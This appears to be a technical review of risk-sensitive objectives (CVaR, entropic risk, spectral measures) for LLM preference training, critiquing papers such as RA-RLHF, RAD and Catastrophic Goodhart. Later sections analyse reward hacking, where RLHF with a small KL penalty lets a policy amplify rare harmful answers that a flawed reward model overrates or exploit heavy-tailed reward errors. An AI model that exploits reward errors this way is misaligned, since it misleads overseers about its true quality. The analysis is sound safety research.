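CVaR can also stay the same when ordinary performance declines. *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick, 2020), a paper on steering robots around moving obstacles, lists this among CVaR's drawbacks. In the example with the extra 4%, CVaR at the 5% level is 2.6. If the loss on the other 95% of pairs rose from 0.1 to 2, CVaR would still be 2.6, although the model's p on those pairs would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.14 and the mean loss would have risen from 0.225 to 2.03. Exponential weighting would reflect the change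 because it gives every pair some weight.

### What CVaR does to disagreement

CVaR has a counterpart to the shrinkage formula for a model that can fit each pair separately. Suppose that a fraction q of annotators, more than half, prefer answer 1. While p is above 0.5, the minority's labels have the higher loss, so the opponent multiplies their share by 1/α. The best p matches the reweighted labels:

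p = 1 − (1 − q)/α, or 0.5 if that is larger.

With q = 0.9, DPO gives p = 0.9 and CVaR at α = 0.5 gives p = 0.8. At α = 0.2, the opponent can reweight the labels to an even split, so p falls to 0.5 and the model favours neither answer. Lowering α further has no effect, because both labels have the same loss at p = 0.5. Exponential weighting at a fixed temperature also moves p towards 0.5, but p never reaches it.

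That formula applies when every pair in the dataset has the same majority. When majorities differ, all pairs share one threshold, which puts a ceiling on p. Pairs with small majorities keep p = q, as in DPO, and pairs with larger majorities have p equal to the ceiling. For example, if half of the pairs have a 60% majority and half have a 99% majority, α = 0.6 gives p = 0.6 for the first half and p = 0.95 for the second. If α is at or below twice the average minority share (2 × 0.205 = 0.41 in this example), the ceiling is 0.5 and the model learns no preferences.

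At α = 0.05, an average minority of 2.5% is enough to cause this. Real models are less flexible and stop training sooner, but the calculation is still a reason not to apply a small α to label losses, because the worst 5% of those losses may consist mostly of ordinary disagreement.

### Coherence and units

Finance researchers often ask whether a risk measure is coherent. Kuhn and colleagues list the four conditions, which date from a 1999 paper by Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath:

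- Adding a constant to the loss adds the same constant to its risk.
- Multiplying the loss by a positive constant multiplies its risk by that constant.
- A loss that is at least as high in every case has at least as high a risk.
- The risk of a weighted average of two losses is at most the same weighted average of their risks.

CVaR and EVaR meet all four. Entropic risk at a fixed τ fails the second, since shrinking all the losses makes it less cautious.

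VaR fails the fourth condition because the VaR of combined risks can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose that two independent faults each cause a loss of 5 with probability 4%. At the 5% level, each has a VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one occurs is 7.8%, so the VaR of their total is 5. CVaR is 4 for each fault and 5.16 for the total, which is less than the sum of 8. Minimising VaR would also place no limit on how severe a model's failures are, provided that they occur on less than 5% of pairs.

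Coherence matters for robust training because, under a mild continuity condition, a coherent measure equals the worst expected loss over some set of distributions. Entropic risk at a fixed τ has no such set and instead penalizes divergence.

CVaR is even less sensitive to units than the second condition requires, because only the order of the losses determines which pairs are in the tail. For a given model, changing β rescales the reward gaps but keeps the pairs in the same order, so the same pairs stay in the tail. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its length can change the order, and therefore which pairs are in the tail.

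### Risk assessed in stages

Some losses unfold in stages, as when a user sends a prompt, the model answers, and the user replies. One can assess the risk of the whole exchange at the start, or assess it after each possible prompt and then take the risk of those assessments. A risk measure has the tower property if the two methods always agree. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) notes that for the mean, this property is the rule that an average of conditional averages equals the overall average.

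Entropic risk also has the property. Given a prompt x, its value is τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ) | x]. Dividing by τ and exponentiating gives E[exp(ℓ/τ) | x]. Averaging this over prompts gives E[exp(ℓ/τ)], the quantity in the one-step formula.

CVaR doesn't have it, and this can produce contradictory rankings. Take two equally common prompts and α = 0.5:

| | Loss on prompt A | CVaR on A | Loss on prompt B | CVaR on B | CVaR overall |
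|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 or 4, equally likely | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Model 2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Model 2 has the lower CVaR on each prompt but the higher CVaR overall. A developer would therefore choose model 2 when evaluating each prompt separately and model 1 when pooling the results.

Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that the entropic family is essentially the only one without this problem. Their theorem covers measures that depend only on the distribution of the final loss and assign a positive risk to any possible positive loss. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that the result holds with only two stages. The family includes the risk-seeking version behind Dr. DPO, as well as the mean and the highest loss as limits. Only these two limits are coherent, so EVaR, a coherent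 measure that is neither of them, also lacks the tower property. According to *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), consistency also requires the same degree of risk aversion at every stage, which rules out lowering τ as a conversation goes on.

Beiglböck and colleagues consider the theorem's first condition too strict because it ignores when people learn the outcome. Applying CVaR afresh at each stage is consistent if the measure may depend on that timing. The caution then grows with each stage, because an opponent who can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at each stage can multiply the probability of a two-stage outcome by up to 1/α². If each word fragment of an answer counted as a stage, even α = 0.5 would allow a factor of about 1,000 after ten fragments.

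### Noisy gradients and the choice of α

CVaR uses little of the data in each training step. Curi and colleagues point out that only about a fraction α of a random batch contributes to the gradient, and the formula multiplies those contributions by 1/α. With 64 pairs and α = 0.05, about three pairs determine the update. They think the resulting noise is a likely reason the standard formula does badly on deep networks. To address this, they sample all examples equally at first, then sample the difficult ones more and more often. *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) adds that the variance typically grows as the tail narrows, which calls for larger samples.

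Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) show in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that, for convex losses, the number of gradient computations needed to minimize CVaR grows in proportion to 1/α. Up to logarithmic factors, no method can improve on this in the worst case. They also show that CVaR computed on batches of n examples is too low on average, by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn). In their experiments with image classifiers, this error was negligible even with batches of about ten. But in a batch of 1/α pairs or fewer, CVaR equals the highest loss, as EVaR does.

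In larger batches, CVaR's cap on each pair's weight gives some protection against wrong labels. With 128 pairs and α = 0.05, no pair can receive more than 16% of the weight, while KLDPO has no such limit.

The level α is also easier to interpret than τ because it is a share of the data. A developer who wants to protect any group that supplies at least 10% of the pairs can set α to 0.1. But entropic risk is often easier to analyse. Can and Gürbüzbalaban chose it partly because they could derive explicit bounds for it, whereas CVaR often requires estimating quantiles numerically.

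### Weighted averages of quantiles

CVaR's flat weights and sharp cutoff are one choice among many. VaR at level u is a quantile of the loss, with a small u referring to the worst cases. Acerbi studies weighted averages of these quantiles, called spectral risk measures:

∫ φ(u) VaR_u(ℓ) du, for u from 0 to 1,

where the weights φ(u) integrate to one. He proves that such a measure is coherent exactly when the weights are never negative and never give a worse case less weight than a better one. CVaR sets φ to 1/α for the worst fraction α and to zero elsewhere. VaR puts all its weight on a single quantile and none on anything worse, so it fails the test.

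Every coherent spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, as *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) explains. A simple mixture is half the mean plus half of CVaR at the 5% level. It still counts the other 95% of cases, but gives each of the worst 5% 21 times as much weight. In the example where 95% of pairs got worse and CVaR stayed at 2.6, this mixture rises from 1.41 to 2.32. Acerbi finds no financial reason to prefer one set of weights over another and leaves the choice to the investor's attitude to risk.

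EVaR's weights depend on how far apart the losses are as well as on their order, so it is not a spectral measure. Delbaen shows that EVaR lies between CVaR and a particular spectral measure, and that it equals that spectral measure when the loss has only two possible values. EVaR can still be written as the highest value over a set of mixtures of CVaRs, but Delbaen found no simple description of that set.

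## Methods that train on the worst answers, and their results

KLDPO and Dr. DPO use risk-sensitive objectives on label losses, but a high label loss often reflects disagreement between annotators rather than harm. A developer who wants fewer harmful answers can instead apply risk aversion to the scores of the model's own answers. This requires reinforcement learning, because the worst answers have to come from the current model rather than a fixed dataset. Higher scores are better, so the tail is the lowest-scoring fraction α of answers.

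### Keeping the lowest-scoring answers

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR to the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. In each training step, their method, RA-RLHF,

1. draws 128 prompts and generates one answer to each,
2. scores the answers with a fixed reward model,
3. keeps the answers with the lowest scores and discards the rest, and
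4. updates the model on the answers it kept, with the usual penalty for departing from the reference model.

Training on only the worst answers from the start can get stuck. The standard gradient for CVaR weights each answer in the tail by its score minus the tail's threshold. This weight is never positive, so the update can only make those answers less likely. If the model gives a pleasant answer to a hostile prompt, that answer scores above the threshold and drops out of the update, so the model learns little from its successes. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with the whole batch and gradually narrow it to the worst answers, adapting a method that Greenberg and colleagues proposed in 2022 for risk-averse reinforcement learning in general. They also start from a model that they have already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so that good answers turn up early.

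The schedule is slow, so training was much less risk-averse than the values of α suggest. For film reviews, α was 0.4 and training lasted 194 steps. The algorithm kept every answer for the first 30 steps and didn't reach the 40% target until step 185. On average, it kept about 73% of each batch. For toxic comments, where α was 0.2, it kept about 62%.

Since each prompt in a batch gets only one answer, the lowest scores mostly belong to difficult prompts, such as a review that opens with insults. Training on the lowest-scoring answers therefore mostly gives difficult prompts more weight. As explained earlier, this doesn't change the best answer to any prompt if the model is flexible enough, but it can change how much the model improves on each prompt in a limited number of steps.

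### Results on hostile prompts

The main experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. It had to finish film reviews positively, and Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw) and web text (RealToxicityPrompts) without toxicity. The tail scores below are averages for answers to the most negative or toxic prompts, not scores for the worst answers to those prompts.

| Task | GPT-2 | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
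|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment | −2.61 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw, non-toxicity | 0.35 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxicity | 1.66 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs. The gains on the two toxicity tasks are several times larger than the variation between runs. The gain on film reviews is about twice its standard error, so it is less certain.

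Chaudhary and colleagues also trained GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, on film reviews. Its tail score was −1.51 with RLHF and improved to −1.11 with RA-RLHF. The result comes from a single run on 70% of the training data. To save memory, they used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference model. Both models are far weaker than current ones, and neither had been trained as a chat assistant.

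RA-RLHF also raised the mean score over all prompts, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J and from 4.29 to 4.58 for GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts. A method that only shifted training from easy prompts to hard ones should score somewhat lower on the easy ones. When Chaudhary and colleagues increased risk aversion on film reviews by lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2, GPT-2's mean score rose from 1.57 to 1.76. More risk aversion therefore had much the same effect as optimizing the reward more strongly on every prompt.

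RA-RLHF was slightly worse than RLHF at general language modelling. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, in this case positive or non-toxic ones. It was higher with RA-RLHF than with RLHF for GPT-2 on film reviews (47.4 against 44.3), on RealToxicityPrompts (155 against 147), and for GPT-J (23.0 against 22.1). It rose further as α fell.

The KL penalty may be part of the reason. The algorithm adjusts β to keep the model's divergence from the reference model near a target, but it measures the divergence only on the answers it keeps. The model could therefore drift further on the high-scoring answers it discards. Comparing RA-RLHF with an RLHF model that has drifted equally far would show how much of the gain comes from training on the worst answers.

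In the film-review examples, neither the sentiment score nor perplexity on a fixed text penalizes a review for contradicting itself. One prompt describes a film as awful and its plot as stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The RA-RLHF model wrote that the acting was fantastic and that the reviewer loved it. Despite the contradiction, its answer scored 0.69, while the RLHF answer scored −1.50.

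### The worst answers to a single prompt

Liu and colleagues' objective, risk-conditioned RLHF, takes the tail separately for each prompt. It computes the CVaR of the scores of each prompt's answers, then averages over prompts. They describe RA-RLHF's objective this way too, although RA-RLHF's algorithm ranks answers to different prompts together. A per-prompt tail includes the worst answers to every prompt, even mildly bad ones that a pooled tail can leave out. The two approaches can rank the same models differently, as the earlier example with two prompts showed.

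The method needs several answers to each prompt, so each training step uses 8 prompts with 32 answers each. It relies on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which for rewards becomes

CVaR = max over t of { t − (1/α) E[max(t − r, 0)] },

where r is an answer's reward minus its share of the KL penalty. A small network predicts the threshold t from the prompt and α. Training raises the prediction when fewer than a fraction α of the answers fall below it, and lowers it when more do.

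An answer that scores above the threshold t counts as t, and one that scores below it counts as t minus 1/α times its shortfall. With α = 0.2 and t = 1, answers that score 1.5 and 5 both count as 1, while an answer that scores 0 counts as −4. Improving an answer that is already above the threshold doesn't increase the objective. But these answers stay in the batch, so training can still raise their probability relative to those below the threshold.

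The user chooses α when running the model. Liu and colleagues add five small sets of weight adjustments to the model's attention layers, along with a small network that mixes them according to α. During training, they pick α at random from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, the additions increase the parameter count by about 1% and training time by 8%. Changing α has the intended effect. Raising it from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the harmlessness score on the worst fifth of answers from 8.55 to 6.12.

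Two simpler ways of letting the user choose α did worse. One was to state α in the prompt, and the other was to train separate models at fixed levels of α and blend their scores for each possible next token. Liu and colleagues explain that blending can't produce an answer that both models rarely give. Suppose one model refuses 98% of the time, another complies 98% of the time, and both give a careful partial answer 1% of the time. An equal blend gives the partial answer only about 5% of the time, even if that answer is best at an intermediate level of risk.

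Liu and colleagues do not settle how a developer should choose α. They warn that anyone who can raise α can make the model less cautious, so they recommend restricting its range for medical, legal and emergency uses.

### What training at one level does at others

To test fixed values of α, Liu and colleagues trained separate Pythia-70M models with RA-RLHF, each at one value. They sampled 64 answers to each test prompt and averaged the scores of the worst 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The harmlessness task uses prompts from the Safe-RLHF dataset, which covers 19 kinds of harm. The film-review score is the probability that a classifier gives to positive sentiment.

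| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| α = 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On harmlessness, training at α = 0.1 scores higher than training at 0.9, even when the score covers the worst 80% of answers. This is surprising because training at 0.9 targets nearly the same quantity as that score, so it should score higher if it works well. Training at 0.7 scored highest on that measure, at 9.16, but by only 0.02. On film reviews, the order reverses, which is the trade-off the theory predicts. RealToxicityPrompts follows the harmlessness pattern by a small margin (−0.086 against −0.094 for the worst 80%, where higher is better).

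The film-review figures have a problem, however. The model trained at α = 0.9 averages 0.49 over the worst 40% of its answers and 0.69 over the worst 60%. The answers in between must then average

(0.6 × 0.69 − 0.4 × 0.49) / 0.2 = 1.09,

which is impossible for a probability. Noise could explain it if each level used different samples, since the standard deviation between runs is about 0.25. But then the reversal, a gap of 0.10, could be noise as well.

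The appendices repeat the experiments on Pythia-2.8B and, for harmlessness, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The scores appear to confirm the results but are too similar to those of the small model, Pythia-70M. For the untrained models, the models with α in the prompt and the fixed-level models, all 84 Pythia-2.8B scores equal the Pythia-70M scores plus a constant. The constant is 0.05 for harmlessness, 0.01 for film reviews and 0.005 for RealToxicityPrompts. The corresponding Llama scores are all 0.11 to 0.13 above those of Pythia-70M.

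Separate training runs on models of such different sizes would not produce constant gaps. Llama should also start far ahead on harmlessness before this fine-tuning, because it is a chat model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, while Pythia-70M was trained only to predict text. Whatever the cause, these tables aren't independent evidence that the method works on larger models.

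Liu and colleagues also used a different model, Gemma 4 31B, to judge the safety of the Pythia-70M answers. On harmlessness, the adjustable model did slightly worse than separate RA-RLHF models trained for each level, which won 52 to 56% of the comparisons. This supports the claim that one adjustable model can nearly replace several fixed ones. The comparison didn't include ordinary RLHF, so it doesn't test whether risk aversion made the answers safer.

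None of these tests measured helpfulness, and a model that refused every request could score well on harmlessness. The printed examples, from Pythia-2.8B, show that the differences between levels of α can be small. When asked how to poison a boss, the model refused at all four levels shown. At α = 0.8, it added that anyone making a lethal poison should do so under professional supervision. That answer scored −2.29, while the answer at α = 0.2 scored 4.53.

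### Average harm and the whole range of harm

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, controls harm separately from helpfulness. Developers train a reward model on labels for helpfulness and a cost model on labels for harm. They then maximise the average reward, with the usual KL penalty, subject to a limit on the average cost:

E[cost] ≤ c.

During training, a multiplier on the cost rises while the model's average cost exceeds the limit. A model can therefore meet a limit of −10 with 99 answers that each have a cost of −11 and one that has a cost of 89.

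*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. The goal is for the reference model's costs to have first-order stochastic dominance over the trained model's, which means that the trained model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost threshold. Equivalently, none of its cost quantiles is higher. The trained model would then be no riskier under any coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution, including CVaR and EVaR.

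Their method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), replaces the limit on average cost with

∫ max( VaR_u(reference) − VaR_u(model), 0 ) du ≥ κ,

where VaR_u is the cost quantile at level u. The integral adds up the model's gains, the amounts by which its quantiles lie below the reference model's. It gives no penalty for quantiles that lie above them, so the constraint doesn't guarantee dominance.

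The constraint is even weaker than Safe RLHF's. The difference between the two models' average costs equals the gains minus the losses. If the reference model has an average cost of zero, Safe RLHF with a limit of −10 requires the gains minus the losses to be at least 10, while RAD with κ = 10 requires only the gains to be at least 10. Suppose that every answer from the reference model costs 0, and that the trained model's answers cost −12 in 99% of cases and 500 in the other 1%. The gains are 11.88, so the model satisfies RAD's constraint, but its average cost is −6.88, which is above Safe RLHF's limit.

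According to Chittepu and colleagues, this gap closes if the model has no losses, since the constraint then guarantees an improvement of κ. They report that the losses typically approach zero as training converges, but the training signal does little to reduce them. Each answer receives a bonus for every quantile that its cost does not exceed, whose size depends on how much lowering that quantile would increase the gains. At quantiles where the model is worse than the reference model, the term in the integral is flat at zero, so a small improvement adds no bonus. Chittepu and colleagues smooth the objective with a technique from optimal transport, which blurs this cutoff. A direct limit on the losses would guarantee dominance.

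RAD can also weight the quantiles. If these are the weights of a spectral risk measure (a weighted average of quantiles), the weighted gains minus the weighted losses equal the improvement in that measure. The guarantee again depends on the losses being zero.

### Safer answers at some cost in helpfulness

Chittepu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. They compared seven versions of RAD with Safe RLHF, using κ = 10 and a cost limit of −10. The cost model classified answers to BeaverTails test prompts as safe or unsafe. For HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training, GPT-4o-mini picked the less harmful answer from each pair.

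| Method | Safe answers, BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF, HarmBench | More harmful | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 12% | 68% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% | similar |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 40% | 32% | lower |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% | 25% | lower |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34% | 29% | lower |
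| RAD, Wang | 96% | 25% | 26% | similar |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30% | 21% | similar |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28% | 20% | similar |

The last four versions give smoothly increasing weight to worse quantiles. The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties.

The CVaR version cut the share of unsafe answers from 7% to 3%. Compared with Safe RLHF, it reduced the CVaR of the cost but raised the average cost, and both differences were more than four times the standard deviation between runs. This is better evidence than RA-RLHF's results that risk aversion has a real effect, because the tail improved while average performance got worse. The model also received lower helpfulness scores, a loss that Chittepu and colleagues suggest may be worthwhile in medical or legal settings.

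The equal-weight and VaR versions of RAD gave fewer safe answers on average than Safe RLHF, although Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models give more than both baselines. Both versions also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 percentage points. The equal-weight result isn't surprising, since that version has the weaker form of the constraint on the average.

The gains were smaller on HarmBench, where the judge was not the model used in training. The CVaR version's lead of 4 percentage points is smaller than the variation between runs. The power version's 10-point lead is more convincing because its win and loss rates varied by only 2 to 3 points. It also kept its helpfulness score close to Safe RLHF's, so for this model a smooth weighting may be a better compromise than CVaR's sharp cutoff. The tests did not count refusals of harmless requests, and the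 helpfulness score can't show how many there were, though the reward model would probably penalize many of them.

### Risk measured token by token

The previous methods score complete answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, assess risk at each token, using ordinary preference pairs and no reward model. They derive their method, Ra-DPO, from a nested risk measure, one that applies a risk measure afresh at every stage. Here, each token is a stage. The loss on a pair is

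−log σ( u − β D(y⁻) + β D(y⁺) ),

where u is the reward gap in ordinary DPO, so that σ(u) = p. D(y) measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model along answer y. At each position, one considers all the possible next tokens z, weighted by their probabilities under the reference model, and applies a risk measure to log[π_ref(z)/π(z)]. D is the sum over positions.

If the risk measure is the mean, D is a sum of KL divergences and the method is close to TDPO, an earlier token-level version of DPO. Ra-DPO uses CVaR or entropic risk instead. Although the theory nests the risk measures, the loss only adds their values over the tokens of an answer, so caution does not build up rapidly as it does when CVaR is applied to the result of another CVaR.

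Because of the last term's sign, a larger D(y⁺) lowers the loss, so training encourages the model to drift further from the reference model on preferred answers. A second version, Ra-DPO2, removes this incentive by treating D(y⁺) as a constant when computing the gradient. Zhang and colleagues present the change as a way to make training more stable.

"Risk" in Ra-DPO means departure from the reference model, which Zhang, Li and colleagues worry could damage the model's reasoning. It has no direct connection to harmful answers, because the reference model may itself give them. The experiments used GPT-2 Large for film reviews and Pythia-1.4B for Anthropic HH, and tracked KL divergence and how accurately the models ranked pairs. The conference version of *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* reports less drift and better performance, but neither KL divergence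 nor ranking accuracy measures how often a model produces something harmful.

### How rare the tested failures were

Chaudhary and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both cite rare, severe harm as a reason for their methods, but they tested them on common failures. In both toxicity datasets that Chaudhary and colleagues used, 30% of the training prompts and half of the test prompts were toxic. The worst 20% of a typical training batch could therefore consist entirely of answers to toxic prompts. Liu and colleagues never trained below α = 0.1, although they note that energy planners use values from 0.01 to 0.1.

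A score over the worst fifth of answers is also too coarse to detect a rare failure. Suppose one answer in 1,000 scores 10 points below the rest of the tail. At α = 0.2, this failure makes up 0.5% of the tail and lowers CVaR by 0.05, which is less than the variation of about 0.2 between training runs in the harmlessness scores that Liu and colleagues report at that level. A sample of 64 answers to a prompt also has only a 6% chance of including the failure, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 answers.

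The choice of scorer limits the evidence further. RA-RLHF and the main tests of risk-conditioned RLHF scored test answers with the same model that supplied the training reward. An answer can end up in the tail because it is harmful or because the scorer misjudged it, and training raises the tail score in both cases. Mistakes in the other direction may matter more for safety. If the scorer gives a harmful answer a high score, the answer never enters the tail, so training doesn't discourage it and the test doesn't count it as a failure.

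## Objectives that favour rare high rewards

Risk-averse training misses a harmful answer if the scorer rates it too highly. Ordinary RLHF has a bigger problem with such answers because it makes them more common, to a degree that depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty.

### The value of a varied reference model

RLHF maximises the trained model's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The opponent with a price on divergence solved the same problem with losses in place of rewards, so the answer carries over:

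max over π of { E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) } = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)],

where E_ref averages over the reference model's answers. With rewards in place of losses, the extra weight falls on good outcomes instead of bad ones, so the right-hand side is a risk-seeking certainty equivalent of the reference model's rewards.

Suppose that half of a reference model's answers earn a reward of 1 and the other half earn 0. At β = 1, the maximum of the KL-regularised objective, β log E[exp(r/β)], is 0.62. If every answer from a second reference model earns 0.6, its maximum is 0.6. Training from the first model therefore reaches a higher objective, even though its average reward is lower at the start. At β = 0.1, the first model's maximum rises to 0.93. When differences in reward are small relative to β, the maximum is roughly the mean reward plus variance/(2β).

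The left-hand side is risk-neutral. It averages the trained model's rewards, so a model that earns 1 or 0 with equal probability does as well as one that always earns 0.5, provided that both are equally far from the reference model. Variance still helps because training can make the better answers more likely, and there is more to gain when the answers differ more. The holder of a stock option likewise benefits from a volatile share price, whatever their attitude to risk, because they can choose whether to exercise the option.

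### Is DPO already robust?

Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO is already a form of robust optimization, which protects against low-quality text in the reference model's training data. They write its objective as maximising E_π[r] over all policies within a fixed KL distance of the reference model, and they liken the result to a worst-case distribution. As with Dr. DPO, this is actually the best case, because the policy chooses the distribution and is trained to favour high rewards. An opponent choosing the distribution would minimise the reward, which gives −β log E_ref[exp(−r/β)]. For the half-and-half model at β = 1, this worst case is 0.38, whereas DPO's objective corresponds to 0.62.

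Their experiments have a simpler explanation, which is that there is less reason to stay close to a worse reference model. They made the reference model worse by adding poor text to its training data, and they left the preference pairs unchanged. On film reviews, β = 0.01 then worked better than β = 0.1, and on Anthropic HH the best β fell as the share of poor text rose. A smaller β also makes the fine-tuned model depend more on the reward, so lowering it would make the results worse if the error were in the preference labels.

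There is a better argument for calling RLHF robust. The KL penalty implies an opponent who changes the rewards. The duality also gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over Δ of E_π[r − Δ], subject to E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

This opponent lowers the reward of each answer y by Δ(y), and its best choice is Δ = β log(π/π_ref). This lowers the reward most for the answers whose probability has grown most, so RLHF guards against some overestimated rewards. The constraint limits this protection. If the reference model gives an answer probability 0.001, exp(Δ/β) can be at most 1,000 for that answer, so the opponent can lower its reward by at most 6.9β. The penalty does not guard against larger errors.

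### A rare answer with a wrongly high reward

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.001. The reward model mistakenly scores this answer 1 and everything else 0. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by exp(1/β).

| β | Multiplier on the odds | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.73% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
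| 0.1 | 22,000 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.9998% |

Halving β squares the multiplier. The harmful answer reaches 50% probability at β = 0.145, where the error in its reward is 6.9β. Making the answer rarer helps little, because the KL penalty grows only logarithmically as the answer's initial probability falls. If that probability were one in a million, the answer would still reach 50% at β = 0.072.

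A real training run may take a while to reach that point, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces, and most batches won't contain one this rare.

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, limits the damage more tightly. An answer can be selected only if it is drawn, so its probability can grow at most n-fold. With n = 16, the harmful answer's probability rises to 1.6%.

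### Catastrophic Goodhart

The example has a single flawed answer with a modest error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with no upper limit. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the error. Their results depend on whether the distribution of X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very high value falls more slowly than any exponential.

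If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If the true values are light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

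The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of rewards above it to about c/t, for some constant c. Here is how this works when the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ and c = 10:

| Threshold t | Probability above t, before | After | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10⁶ | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

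In the last row, only one answer in 100,000 scores above the threshold, and the rest are as good as before. The average reward has still risen by 15, with almost no increase in KL divergence. This is the same heavy-tail failure as with the KL ball, except that the policy now chooses the distribution instead of the opponent. The reference model's certainty equivalent, β log E_ref[exp(r/β)], is infinite at every β.

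The result is more encouraging for light tails. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of true value. Light tails rule out the catastrophe in the table but not ordinary overestimates. In the harmful-answer example, every reward is bounded, so no tail is heavy, but the policy still shifts to the harmful answer when β is small.

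The distinction between heavy and light tails applies beyond KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also consider accepting only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, heavy-tailed errors leave the true value at its original average, while light-tailed errors let it grow.

They don't predict that every run with heavy-tailed rewards will end this way. The bad policies are only one kind of high-scoring policy, and the course of training determines which kind emerges. They think this outcome is more likely when developers keep adjusting β to hold the KL divergence at a target, as some RLHF implementations do. With the divergence fixed, a policy can raise its average reward by making rare exploits more extreme and letting ordinary answers get worse.

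"Catastrophic Goodhart" tests whether real reward models have heavy tails, using a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama would almost never write it. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and the KL divergence from Llama by 13.35.

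This is reassuring about those two models, but less so about others. A sample of 16,000 texts will usually miss a flaw that appears once in a million, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues expect that future reward models may have heavier tails.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

One remedy is to penalise large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. The chi-squared divergence does this by squaring them:

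χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²].

From the first row of the heavy-tail table to the last, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to 100 million. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average reward can rise by at most √(χ² × σ²), where σ² is the variance of the reference model's rewards. If this variance is finite, limiting χ² therefore limits the gain from extreme rewards.

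Replacing the KL divergence with half the chi-squared divergence also helps in the harmful-answer example, where no tail is heavy. The two are almost equal when the probabilities change little. With the chi-squared penalty, the harmful answer's probability is about 0.001 + 0.001/β. At β = 0.1 this is 1.1%, compared with 96% under the KL divergence, and halving β raises it only to 2.1%.

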